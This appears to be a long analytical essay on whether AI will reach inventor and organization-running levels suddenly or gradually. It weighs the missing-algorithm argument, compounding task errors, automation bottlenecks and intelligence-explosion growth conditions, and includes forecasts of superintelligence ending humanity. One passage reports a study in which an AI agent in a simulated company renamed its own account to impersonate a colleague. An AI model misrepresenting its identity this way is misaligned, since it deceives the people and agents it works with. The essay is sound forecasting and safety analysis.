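If most of the benefit of sharing comes at the start, better sharing may not bring another huge gain. Going from no sharing to 1% might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. Yudkowsky raised this possibility and answered that the printing press seems to have done more for civilization than one would expect if speech had already brought most of the gain. That is suggestive, but Europe changed in many other ways after the printing press, so it is hard to know how much printing contributed.

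#### Size or design?

If a brain three or four times larger were enough to explain the gap in ability between chimpanzees and people, AI should have shown a similar jump by now. Yudkowsky and Soares say GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. That is a 1,200-fold increase in about four years, or roughly five quadruplings. The models became much more useful, but no single quadrupling produced a jump that large.

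In 2013 Yudkowsky himself thought people differed from chimpanzees mostly in how their brains work, not in brain size. He argued that evolution would have produced us much sooner if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough. The comparison with apes therefore better supports a jump from an undiscovered improvement in design than a jump from building a larger model.

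The comparison with chimpanzees applies to both innovating and running organizations, since chimpanzees neither invent technology nor run large organizations. If AI follows the same pattern, there should be no long period in which AI makes a tenth as many inventions as people do, or runs firms with a tenth of their success. Yudkowsky made a more definite forecast. He expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligence kills everyone, without output first doubling within four years. Such a doubling would be strong evidence against his view, while its absence would be weaker evidence for it, because slow adoption would also explain the lack of a doubling.

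### One simple idea

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain to make future AI safe, has a specific proposal for the missing design. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) is roughly as follows.

1. The human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm, and it can learn anything from language to running a billion-dollar company.
2. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome.
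3. Language models don't use it, and nobody yet knows how it works.
4. When somebody works it out, AI will go from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little further work.

Byrnes guesses that the last step would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, over at most two years. The scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system, in perhaps a couple of weeks. He expects this in "probably 5–25 years", but says nobody really knows. Unlike many people who expect a fast takeoff, he doesn't think AI has to improve itself first.

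Even if the first three points are right, the fourth doesn't follow, since a simple algorithm can take a long time to get working. Byrnes supports the fourth point by contrasting two ways of learning. He argues that a language model gets good quickly by imitating human text, then has trouble going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a system to human level would be very hard, but the same process would then take it further with little extra effort. His example of what imitation can't do is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which was created by children who had no grammatical language to copy.

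#### Why has nobody found it?

Laboratories spend billions of dollars a year on AI, so they have a strong incentive to look for a better algorithm. Byrnes accepts that extremely profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years, but lists some inventions that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. In a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, Nuño Sempere adds several "cheap physics hacks", such as the Bessemer process for making steel and the de Laval nozzle, which speeds up a stream of gas.

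Suitcase wheels are a weak comparison because nobody spent billions looking for them. Byrnes's better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It carries a million-dollar prize and mathematicians have failed to prove it for generations, yet the proof might still turn out to be elegant. But a proof with a hole in it is little use, whereas a learning algorithm that needs a thousand times more computing power than the brain can still learn.

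AI Impacts objects that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. To expect a large jump here, we would need a reason to think intelligence is unusually simple even among simple inventions. Deep learning may also already be the simple idea. The remaining work would then mostly be adding hardware and making adjustments, which we would normally expect to bring gradual progress.

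#### Would there be a weaker version first?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects researchers to find an inefficient version of the new algorithm first. They would run it in a large data centre, probably combined with a language model, and it would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. Greenblatt also thinks one could explain the core of today's language models in about 30 pages, but that it took many years of work to make them this good.

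Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates that a Go program of that type needs about 30 to 300 times more computing power to climb 5.5 standard deviations, from a skilled player's level to far beyond the best human's. This assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power moves the program two to four standard deviations up the range of human players. For AI that is overtaking top experts in practice, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same climb would take almost 40,000 times more computing power.

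Byrnes replied that in his analogy language models correspond to the older Go programs, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. But the older programs were already quite good at Go. Greenblatt pointed out that if the analogy holds, language models would do a substantial share of human work before the new method overtook them, so superintelligence wouldn't arrive in a world much like today's. Greenblatt's argument is the stronger one. In a note from July 2026, Byrnes added that if language models have needed a long series of small improvements, it is because they rely on data and computing power in a way that a brain-like system wouldn't. That might well be true, but nobody can check it without knowing the brain's algorithm.

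Another commenter argued that natural selection keeps only changes that help straight away, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts. The reply was that someone copying the finished product may still get nothing useful from a partial copy. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may do nothing until you fit the last piece.

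This is probably the best argument for a jump in the exchange, but it assumes that researchers will reach human-level AI by copying the brain. Developers built language models by keeping whatever improved the results, which is more like how the steam engine was first developed than like copying a finished one.

Christiano's argument also requires people to use the weaker version, and Byrnes doubts that they would. He argues that an engineer with a month to spend on a brain-like system would do better to improve it than to prepare it for customers. He also thinks the developers wouldn't need the customers' money, because they would have so little computing power to pay for. This is plausible for a small group with patient backers, but less so for a company with competitors and investors.

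Byrnes's test for AGI is close to level 5. An AI must write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help. He expects an algorithm that passes to invent new scientific theories too, which would cover level 4. If he is right, language models will never pass his test, whatever tools and extra training they get, so a single language model that built such a company would refute him. He also rules out a brain-like AI that does useful work for several years before becoming superintelligent, but nobody can test that until somebody builds one. Smooth progress in language models is not evidence against him, since he thinks they are the wrong kind of system.

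### Learning on the job

A more modest version of the jump view requires no new theory of intelligence. Current systems may have all but one or two of the abilities needed to manage a company or make discoveries. If a job requires all of its abilities together, adding the last one immediately makes the others usable.

Suppose a task needs eleven skills, and an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of the first ten right but only a 1% chance with the eleventh. If the chances are independent, it completes the task about 0.6% of the time. Once the eleventh skill also reaches 95%, it completes the task 57% of the time. This is a jump only if the eleventh skill improves suddenly. If that skill goes from 1% to 10% and then to 30%, the agent's success rate rises to 6% and then to 18%, which gives people warning before it reaches 57%.

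The most popular candidate for the eleventh skill is continual learning, the ability to learn on the job and retain the lessons. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't gain experience as an employee does. A shop manager learns over six months which supplier is usually late and which customer complains about everything. An agent can write down these facts and reread them later, but a feel for when a negotiation is going badly is harder to write down.

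Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and continual learning may be holding AI back in a way that never affected people. They write that something may "click" once developers fix this. They present it as one of perhaps a dozen possible missing pieces and offer no test results to show that it is the right one.

There is a good case that continual learning comes in degrees. According to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, the brain, like an AI model, learns in training runs, but its runs are short and frequent, and some happen during sleep, when it replays recent memories. A developer could move toward this by retraining a model every six months, then every month, then every night. On this view, AI would start to learn on the job gradually.

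Greenblatt (2025) argues that AI may not need a general method of continual learning. An AI that has to learn a new job could design its own training exercises and practise on them. If this takes little time and money, the result is much the same as with a general method.

These arguments rest on how brains and models work, and none of them includes a measurement. A useful experiment would give copies of one agent the same job for several months, updating the parameters of some nightly, some monthly and some never. If performance rose steadily with more frequent updates, continual learning would be one more input that improves agents by degrees. If the agents did poorly until updates passed a certain frequency and then did very well, the jump view would be much more plausible.

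Continual learning could also make a jump harder to notice. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail a test and later work out how to do what the test required. Its abilities could then grow a lot without its developer releasing a new model, and safety tests run before release would miss the gain.

This ability matters most for AI-run organizations, because a business depends on knowledge that builds up over months. If agents need it, no agent without it should be able to run a business well for a year, however good its notes are.

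### Choosing the question

The ability AI lacks for innovation may be judging which ideas are worth pursuing. *A Bear Case* (2025) claims that language models, left to themselves, pick the obviously right ideas no more often than chance. Users tend not to notice because they pick the ideas themselves, with so little effort.

Picking the best of eight suggestions takes only three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. But if the other seven lead nowhere, the project depends on that choice. A model that wrote all eight suggestions and did all the later work could look like an inventor and still fail completely without someone to choose.

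According to *A Bear Case*, this problem has seemed easy to fix since GPT-3.5, or even GPT-2, but has turned out not to be. One of its examples is the reasoning of R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Even if the diagnosis was right, the long wait for a fix doesn't show that good judgement will appear all at once.

If this ability is missing, models should keep solving problems people give them without getting better at finding good problems. A slow rise in the share of models' self-chosen questions that are worthwhile would be evidence against a jump to level 4 on its stricter reading.

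### Metrics that start from zero

The number of companies run entirely by AI has to go from zero to one at some point. AI Impacts doesn't count such a first example as a jump, but a new technology can be impressive from the start. AI Impacts gives the example of the first aeroplane, which was about 40 feet wide, although nobody had worked up to that width from flying machines the size of an atom. AGI would be unusually new, so it might start high on a measure that matters more than width. For example, the number of important discoveries that AI makes without human help might go from none to hundreds in its first year.

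AI Impacts replies that when an outcome matters, people have usually been pursuing it by other means, so we can look at an older and broader metric. If AI suddenly gained a new trait that could transform the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit should jump as well. The width of the first aeroplane could start high because hardly anyone cared about width. AI Impacts would reconsider if somebody found a technology that started high on an important metric without moving any broader one.

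This reply works well for AI-run organizations, since profit is a large part of what companies are for. If the first company without human staff earns about as much as a similar company with three employees, going from zero such companies to one matters little. The reply works less well for inventions, because an inventor may wait decades for a profit, or other people may make it, so a jump in discovery might not affect profits for years. The number of major open problems solved each year would be a better metric, but it is small and varies a lot, which makes a jump hard to detect.

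Copying can make an existing jump larger, but it can't turn gradual progress into a jump. It therefore makes a high starting level seem more likely than it is. Once one AI can run a company, its developer can start thousands of copies within days, but this is true of all software. AI Impacts observes that when somebody writes a better audio player, each copy replaces one that was only slightly worse.

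If AI starts at a high level, there should be no long series of weak first attempts. The argument is wrong about level 5 if AI-run companies begin as small shops that lose money, then break even, then make a modest profit. It is also wrong about level 4 if the first unaided discoveries are minor and later ones become more important only slowly.

### Superhuman at everything except the last skill

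An AI can replace a person only when it is good enough at every part of the job. By the time its weakest skill reaches that standard, its other skills will probably be far above it, so the first AI that can replace a manager will be much better than the manager at most of the work. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Bicycle safety might then jump when the cars become common.

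The usual answer is that AI can take over a person's work gradually. Drivers already use computers for navigation, so self-driving cars won't bring a jump in that skill. Similarly, a company can let AI do its accounts and draft its contracts while people handle the negotiations. The company then gets most of the benefit of AI's best skills before the last employee leaves. AI Impacts also notes that one kind of process often replaces another, so if such replacements regularly caused large jumps, those jumps would be more common than they are.

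But AI Impacts admits that some skills can't be shared this way. A computer may react much faster than a person, but it can't make a human driver react faster. This exception matters for organizations because if a person has to approve every important decision, the company can't make those decisions faster than that person can read. Removing the last approval could let it make thousands a day, although customers, suppliers and courts would still take time to respond.

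The argument is weaker for invention. A model that works on pure mathematics could speed up a lot once it no longer needed a person to choose problems and check proofs, but a model that designs batteries would still need somebody to build and test them. A battery meant to last ten years takes a long time to test.

If uneven skills do cause a jump, the first organization to run without people should be far faster or cheaper than rivals that keep a few people in charge. A company that gained almost nothing when its last manager left would be evidence against the argument. This kind of jump doesn't require an undiscovered algorithm. Every skill could improve at its usual rate, and the company's output would still leap when the weakest skill became good enough.

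## The case that steady improvement gives sudden results

An ability can improve steadily while its results change abruptly. AI agents might fail at a company's month-end accounts for two years, then manage them unaided after an upgrade no bigger than the ones before it. With a threshold effect like this, people who expect gradual arrival would correctly predict how the models improve but miss how suddenly the consequences follow.

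Steady improvement in AI could give sudden results in several ways. A single mistake can ruin a long task, the last tasks that people still do can delay all the others, and an employer may switch from people to AI as soon as AI is slightly cheaper.

### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task takes n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p. If one mistake ruins the task, and the chance of a mistake is the same at every step whatever happened earlier, then

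chance of success = p^n.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this round to find the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate s:

n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p).

| Step reliability | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
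| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

An agent whose accuracy on each step rises from 95% to 99% looks only slightly better on any one step, but it goes from almost never finishing a 100-step task to finishing more than a third of the time. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made of short questions can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

The rise is less sudden if one counts mistakes instead of successes. Suppose an agent's error rate per step starts at 10% and halves every year. Its chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake is then 0.003%, 0.6%, 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86% in successive years. The climb is steep, but it takes several years, and anyone who tests the agent can observe it.

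Success rates rise about as fast on long tasks as on short ones, but the rise starts later. The chance of success depends almost entirely on the expected number of mistakes, which has to fall from about 2.3 to 0.1 for success to go from 10% to 90%. That takes about four and a half halvings of the error rate, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If the error rate halves every seven months, the rise takes about two and a half years, and if it halves every four months, about a year and a half. A company would find it hard to reorganize in that time, but it would have some warning.

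Whether this counts as a jump depends on the curve used to extend the earlier readings. A straight line through the first two yearly readings, 0.003% and 0.6%, predicts 1.2% for the third year. The actual 8% is about 11 years ahead of that line, which AI Impacts would call a moderate jump. An exponential curve through the same two readings predicts far more than 8%, so by that measure there is no jump.

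### Mistakes that spread and mistakes that agents repair

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but Sinha and colleagues found that they often aren't. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models answered without reasoning first, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model got the whole sequence right less than half the time. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

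Part of the trouble was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models made more errors later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this problem. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do four additions in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, did over 100. That jump came from a change of method, so it is better evidence for a missing ability than for a threshold effect.

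An agent can also complete more tasks at the same average reliability if its mistakes are concentrated in some of them. If an agent is 98% reliable per step on half of its 100-step tasks and perfect on the other half, its average reliability is 99%, but it completes 57% of the tasks, compared with 37% if it were 99% reliable on every step. Real agents seem to have tasks they can do and tasks they can't. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Many failures are therefore probably not random.

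Recovering from mistakes matters even more. If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, its rate of lasting mistakes falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). On a 100-step task, an agent that is 95% reliable per step and repairs 80% of its mistakes does as well as one that is 99% reliable and repairs none. If the first agent repairs 98% of its mistakes, it finishes 90% of the time. An agent could therefore go from nearly useless to dependable while making mistakes just as often as before. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating them.

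AI agents still have a lot of room for improvement. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents share a task. Half of the original mistakes came within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence of the mistake before the task failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fixed it. Because the study covered only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover from mistakes.

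Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent wouldn't have restored the account name. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. An AI running a real business would often face this problem, because a payment or an email to a customer is hard to take back.

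### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

The same arithmetic was behind an earlier argument about language models. *Emergent abilities of large language models* (Wei et al., 2022) argued that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, so tests of smaller models don't predict them. *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that the way researchers score the tests can create such jumps.

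Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%. Its score rises steadily if the test gives credit for each digit, but goes from 3% to 33% to 77% if all five digits have to be right. A researcher who sees only the second set of scores may think the model has suddenly learned arithmetic.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a good point about what happens inside the model, but the jump is still real for the person using it, because an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. Partial credit is better for predicting how the next model will perform, while all-or-nothing scoring is often better for deciding whether to use it. Sinha and colleagues' work can be read as an update to this dispute, since it shows the per-step score flattening out while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing.

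The largest recent test found mostly gradual change. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked workers to rate language models' answers to tasks from the workers' own occupations. The study covered 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and collected over 60,000 ratings on more than 6,000 kinds of task. If AI arrived in "crashing waves", models would go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, whereas in a "rising tide" success would increase a little across all tasks.

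Mertens and colleagues found broad, gradual improvement, even though they used an all-or-nothing score that counted an answer as a success only if it was usable without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Management and science, the fields closest to levels 5 and 4, followed the same pattern, with average success rates of 56% and 55% across all the models.

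Task length made surprisingly little difference. Making a task ten times as long would lower the success rate from 60% to about 53%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, it would fall to about 34%. They think the most likely explanation is that METR's software and research tasks have more definite right answers, while their own tasks cover a wider mix of knowledge and skills.

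Another explanation seems at least as likely. Mertens and colleagues put all the information needed into the prompt and asked for no more than 700 words. A job that takes a person a week became one short piece of writing, so the model never had to get a hundred actions right in a row. The study is good evidence that AI's usefulness for written work rises by degrees, but it hardly tests the calculation about long chains. It also gave each example to only five models, too few to show whether particular tasks change suddenly from failure to success while the average rises smoothly.

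### The last few tasks

A chain of steps can fail because of one mistake, but it can also be slow because of one step. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s).

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the work that isn't automated limits how fast a whole project can go. If automated work takes almost no time, a project goes about ten times as fast when 90% of the work is automated and about a hundred times as fast at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, as does automating the first half of the work. If the automated share rises by a few points a year, most of the acceleration comes in the last year or two.

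The formula exaggerates the speed-up because it assumes AI's work is instant. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people would, the speed-up is about 5 when AI does 90% of the work and 9 when it does 99%, and it never exceeds 10. AI can also create new work for people. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a scientific topic and told them to make progress on it, without supplying any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months.

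Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a survey in which 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Suppose AI takes over 90 hours of a 100-hour project. If checking takes a quarter of the time saved, people still work 32.5 hours, and the project goes about three times as fast rather than ten times as fast. Until someone automates the checking too, a large rise in AI output brings a much smaller rise in reliable results.

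The formula also assumes that people can move to the work that remains. Suppose a firm has ten specialists, each of whom does one stage of every order. If AI takes over nine stages and the nine specialists can all learn the tenth, the firm can handle ten times as many orders. If none of them can, the firm needs far fewer staff but handles no more orders than before. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes this effect, so tasks that AI can't do hold back output less when workers move to them faster. Slow retraining makes the final step more abrupt, because output hardly rises until AI can do the tenth stage too.

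Employment may follow a similar pattern. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that a person keeps a job as long as AI can't do at least one of its core tasks. Suppose every job has 20 such tasks and AI's abilities are spread across them at random. When AI can do 90% of all tasks, it can fully replace people in about 12% of jobs. At 95% the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Real abilities aren't spread at random, and employers can divide jobs up differently, so the real increase is probably more gradual.

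#### The O-ring model

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which one failed task ruins the whole product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, output depends on the quality of all the tasks multiplied together, so a firm can't make up for one bad worker by hiring several good ones for other tasks.

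In a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), the economist David Autor noted that making one step more reliable raises the value of improving all the others. Suppose a product needs ten tasks and nine of them succeed 90% of the time. Raising the tenth from 90% to 100% adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of a good product. If the other nine succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement adds about 9 points. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) extends the model to workers with two tasks each, and improving one worker's output is still worth more when colleagues do their work well.

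Kremer's model suggests that a fast finish is more likely, because fixing one poor step is worth little while most of the others are poor but a great deal once it is the only one left. Laboratories and their customers then have a strong reason to work on it. But until it is fixed, people who do that step well also become more valuable, so firms may pay them more and keep them longer than their small share of the work would suggest.

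### When an employer switches

An employer's choice between a person and an AI system can add a jump of its own. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a firm that fills each post in the cheapest way after allowing for risk. The firm replaces a person when

AI's cost + λ × AI's risk < person's cost + λ × person's risk,

where λ is how much the firm minds risk. AI's risks include errors, legal trouble and damage to the firm's reputation. Banerjee and Singh assume that AI's cost rises no faster with ability than a person's pay rises with skill, and that training costs per post shrink as more posts use the same system. They also treat costs as proportional to the amount of work and put no limit on how much of it one system can take over. Under these conditions the cheapest choice is nearly always all or nothing, so the firm goes straight from people to AI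 when the two sides of the inequality cross.

Banerjee and Singh's worked example is a professional services firm with 341 staff, 256 of whom are analysts. An analyst costs $101,500 a year after allowing for risk, and an AI system costs about $41,000, of which $30,000 is an allowance for risk. At these prices the firm should already have replaced every analyst. Real firms still employ many analysts, so either AI's risks are larger than the example assumes or something outside the model holds firms back. The model leaves out office politics, staff resistance and the effect of mass replacement on wages.

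The example also shows how sharp the switch is. The allowance for AI's risk is $20,000 multiplied by a λ of 1.5. If the $20,000 were $61,000, the firm would keep all 256 analysts. At $60,000 it would replace them all, but save only about $550 per post, or half a percent of what an analyst costs, because the two options cost almost the same at the point of switching. Employment therefore changes suddenly at this kind of threshold while profit barely changes, and redundancy payments alone would be enough to delay the switch.

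A whole organization wouldn't switch at once either. In the example, replacing the chief executive would save the most money, but Banerjee and Singh assume that accountability and legal exposure make replacement hardest at the top. With their figures, the pressure to replace people is strongest for middle managers. The firm would become AI-run in a series of jumps, one for each kind of job, and full automation would come only when AI was cheapest for every task.

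Banerjee and Singh say their result explains why replacement by AI appears sudden, but they offer no data on when firms have switched. They also accept that non-linear costs or other constraints, which most real firms have, can make the change gradual, so the abrupt transitions come mainly from the model's simplicity.

### Why the total may still be smooth

People can cover the steps that AI does badly, so the value of a supervised agent rises by degrees. An agent that is 95% reliable per step finishes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time. If a person checks its work every ten steps and sends back any block with a mistake, 60% of the blocks pass the first time, and the agent is already a useful assistant. At 99% reliability, 90% of the blocks pass, and at 99.9%, about 99% do. Over the same range, an unsupervised agent's success rate on the whole task goes from 0.6% to 90%.

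This is a strong reply as long as inspection is quick. Checking a column of figures takes little time, but an experienced manager might need a day to find out that a supplier contract is a bad deal. Somebody also has to decide when to stop inspecting, and that could still be a sudden change for the inspectors.

Threshold effects should be stronger for AI that runs organizations than for AI that innovates, at least in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check the result. A laboratory can have an agent attempt a proof a thousand times and keep one that works. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one will almost certainly succeed, so an unreliable agent can make discoveries wherever checking is easy. METR's data suggest that attempts are far from independent, which makes repetition less useful, though probably not useless. A company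 can't repeat a year a thousand times and keep the best one, so it has to live with mistakes such as a bad payment.

Firms would also switch at different times. As Banerjee and Singh point out, two firms with the same AI may decide differently because one minds risk more or can spread the cost over more posts. Suppose 1,000 firms each replace all their analysts at once, but the AI risk at which they switch is spread evenly from $100,000 down to $20,000. If the risk falls by $10,000 a year, 125 firms switch each year and the whole industry takes eight years, so national statistics show a steady trend even though each analyst experiences a jump.

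The trend is smooth only if the switching points are spread out. If a regulator approves an AI system for every hospital on the same day, many hospitals may adopt it together. Firms also copy each other, and Banerjee and Singh expect each new user to make AI cheaper for the next by sharing the cost of training. That saving is small in their example, since training accounts for only about $2,000 of the $41,000.

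### What forecasters should measure

The share of long tasks an agent completes gives little early warning that its success rate is about to climb. If the agent's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its error rate halves, but it would most likely score zero both times on a test of fifty 100-step tasks. A forecaster who looked only at these scores would see two years without progress just before they began to rise, but could estimate when the rise would start by also tracking mistakes per step.

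Measuring step reliability isn't enough. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the models were almost perfect on the first turn, and nothing in that turn indicated that they would fail by turn 15. Researchers need to measure reliability late in long runs and record how often agents notice and repair their mistakes. A step is also hard to define when the task is to run a shop. Wang and colleagues cite a simulated vending business in which every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

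Repeating each task can reveal differences in reliability that an average score hides. An agent that always completes the same half of its tasks has the same average score as one that has a 50% chance of completing each task. But if every task is run twice, the first agent succeeds both times on half of them, and the second on only about a quarter. An employer could leave the first agent alone with the tasks it can do, while the second would need constant supervision.

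Repeated runs may also show whether an agent becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout a task, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. METR's 80% time horizons would then be about a third as long as its 50% ones, but METR found in 2025 that they were between a sixth and a quarter as long. Zhao quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that the risk probably falls as the task goes on.

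Zhao shows that a graph of success against task length can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure is constant during a task. If some tasks are much harder than others, the agent fails the hard ones early, so its successes at greater lengths are mostly on easy ones. The risk then appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs give more information, because if the risk is constant within each task, an agent should succeed twice in a row on a task as often as it succeeds once on a task twice as long.

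In one release of METR's data, the five leading models succeeded twice in a row more often than that. Under Zhao's assumptions, this is evidence against a constant or falling risk. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human working times. Zhao also warns that human working time may be a loose measure of difficulty, and that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could distinguish the two explanations. Seeing the same agent run the same business for a week, a month and a quarter would help in judging when an agent could run a company for a year.

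## The case that AI research done by AI would speed the climb

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Good was describing a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. People still run the research, but AI does a growing share of it.

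The loop matters for OpenAI's levels because AI research is a kind of invention. An AI that made its own discoveries about how to build AI would be an innovator (level 4), and its discoveries might lead to an AI that can run organizations (level 5) much sooner. AI could then take many years to reach level 4 but very few more to reach level 5.

People often call this "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase only for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether AI progress would keep speeding up if nobody added researchers or computing power. They call this a "self-sustaining acceleration" and use "intelligence explosion"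 only for the extreme case in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

### How a smooth loop could look like a jump

Suppose getting from level 4 to level 5 would take ten years at today's pace, but AI keeps getting better at the research, so each year's worth of progress takes 30% less time than the one before. The ten years' worth then takes about three years and three months, and the last five years' worth takes less than six months. People inside the laboratory see each step go somewhat faster than the previous one, while a customer who gets a new model every six months sees five years of progress arrive in a single release.

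If the same series went on forever, it would produce infinite progress in three years and four months. Something would stop it first, but it wouldn't need to run for long to carry AI from one level to the next.

Something similar may have happened on a small scale in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's progress looks like a steeper slope when the models it had trained but not released are included, whereas the scores of its public models alone fit one sudden step, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish, and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

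### The growth condition

Economists often describe technological progress with a formula that goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β.

A is the level of the technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an improvement to language models that a laboratory can't discover twice.

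The loop comes in when research output depends on the technology itself. If R rises in proportion to A^m, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λm − β), so growth speeds up as AI improves only if

λm > β.

For growth to speed up, each gain in AI must therefore raise research output by enough to outweigh both the duplicated work and the greater difficulty of the next idea. For example, if β and λ are both 1, research output has to more than double whenever A doubles. If it exactly doubles, A grows at a constant percentage rate, and if it rises by less, growth slows. If λ is 0.5 instead, research output has to more than quadruple.

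Most technologies fall well short of this. Cunningham and colleagues note that in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. But a better AI, unlike a better strain of wheat, can do some of the work of developing its successor.

Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because even with AI doing all the research on AI, progress could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Progress could also speed up long before AI does all the research. METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic risk report in May for overlooking this possibility.

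### Why AI has to get both abler and cheaper

In the standard formula, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli, who works at the research organization GovAI, finds this implausible. The formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency. To test whether the loop can sustain itself, he keeps the number of researchers and computing power fixed.

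Efficiency alone isn't enough, because the tasks that only people can do hold everything else up. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ)),

where L is the number of researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how far plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, this is the same bottleneck formula that limits any partly automated process, and an AI that can do 90% of the tasks raises output at most tenfold. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which puts the ceiling at about 370-fold, so his model is quite forgiving about human bottlenecks.

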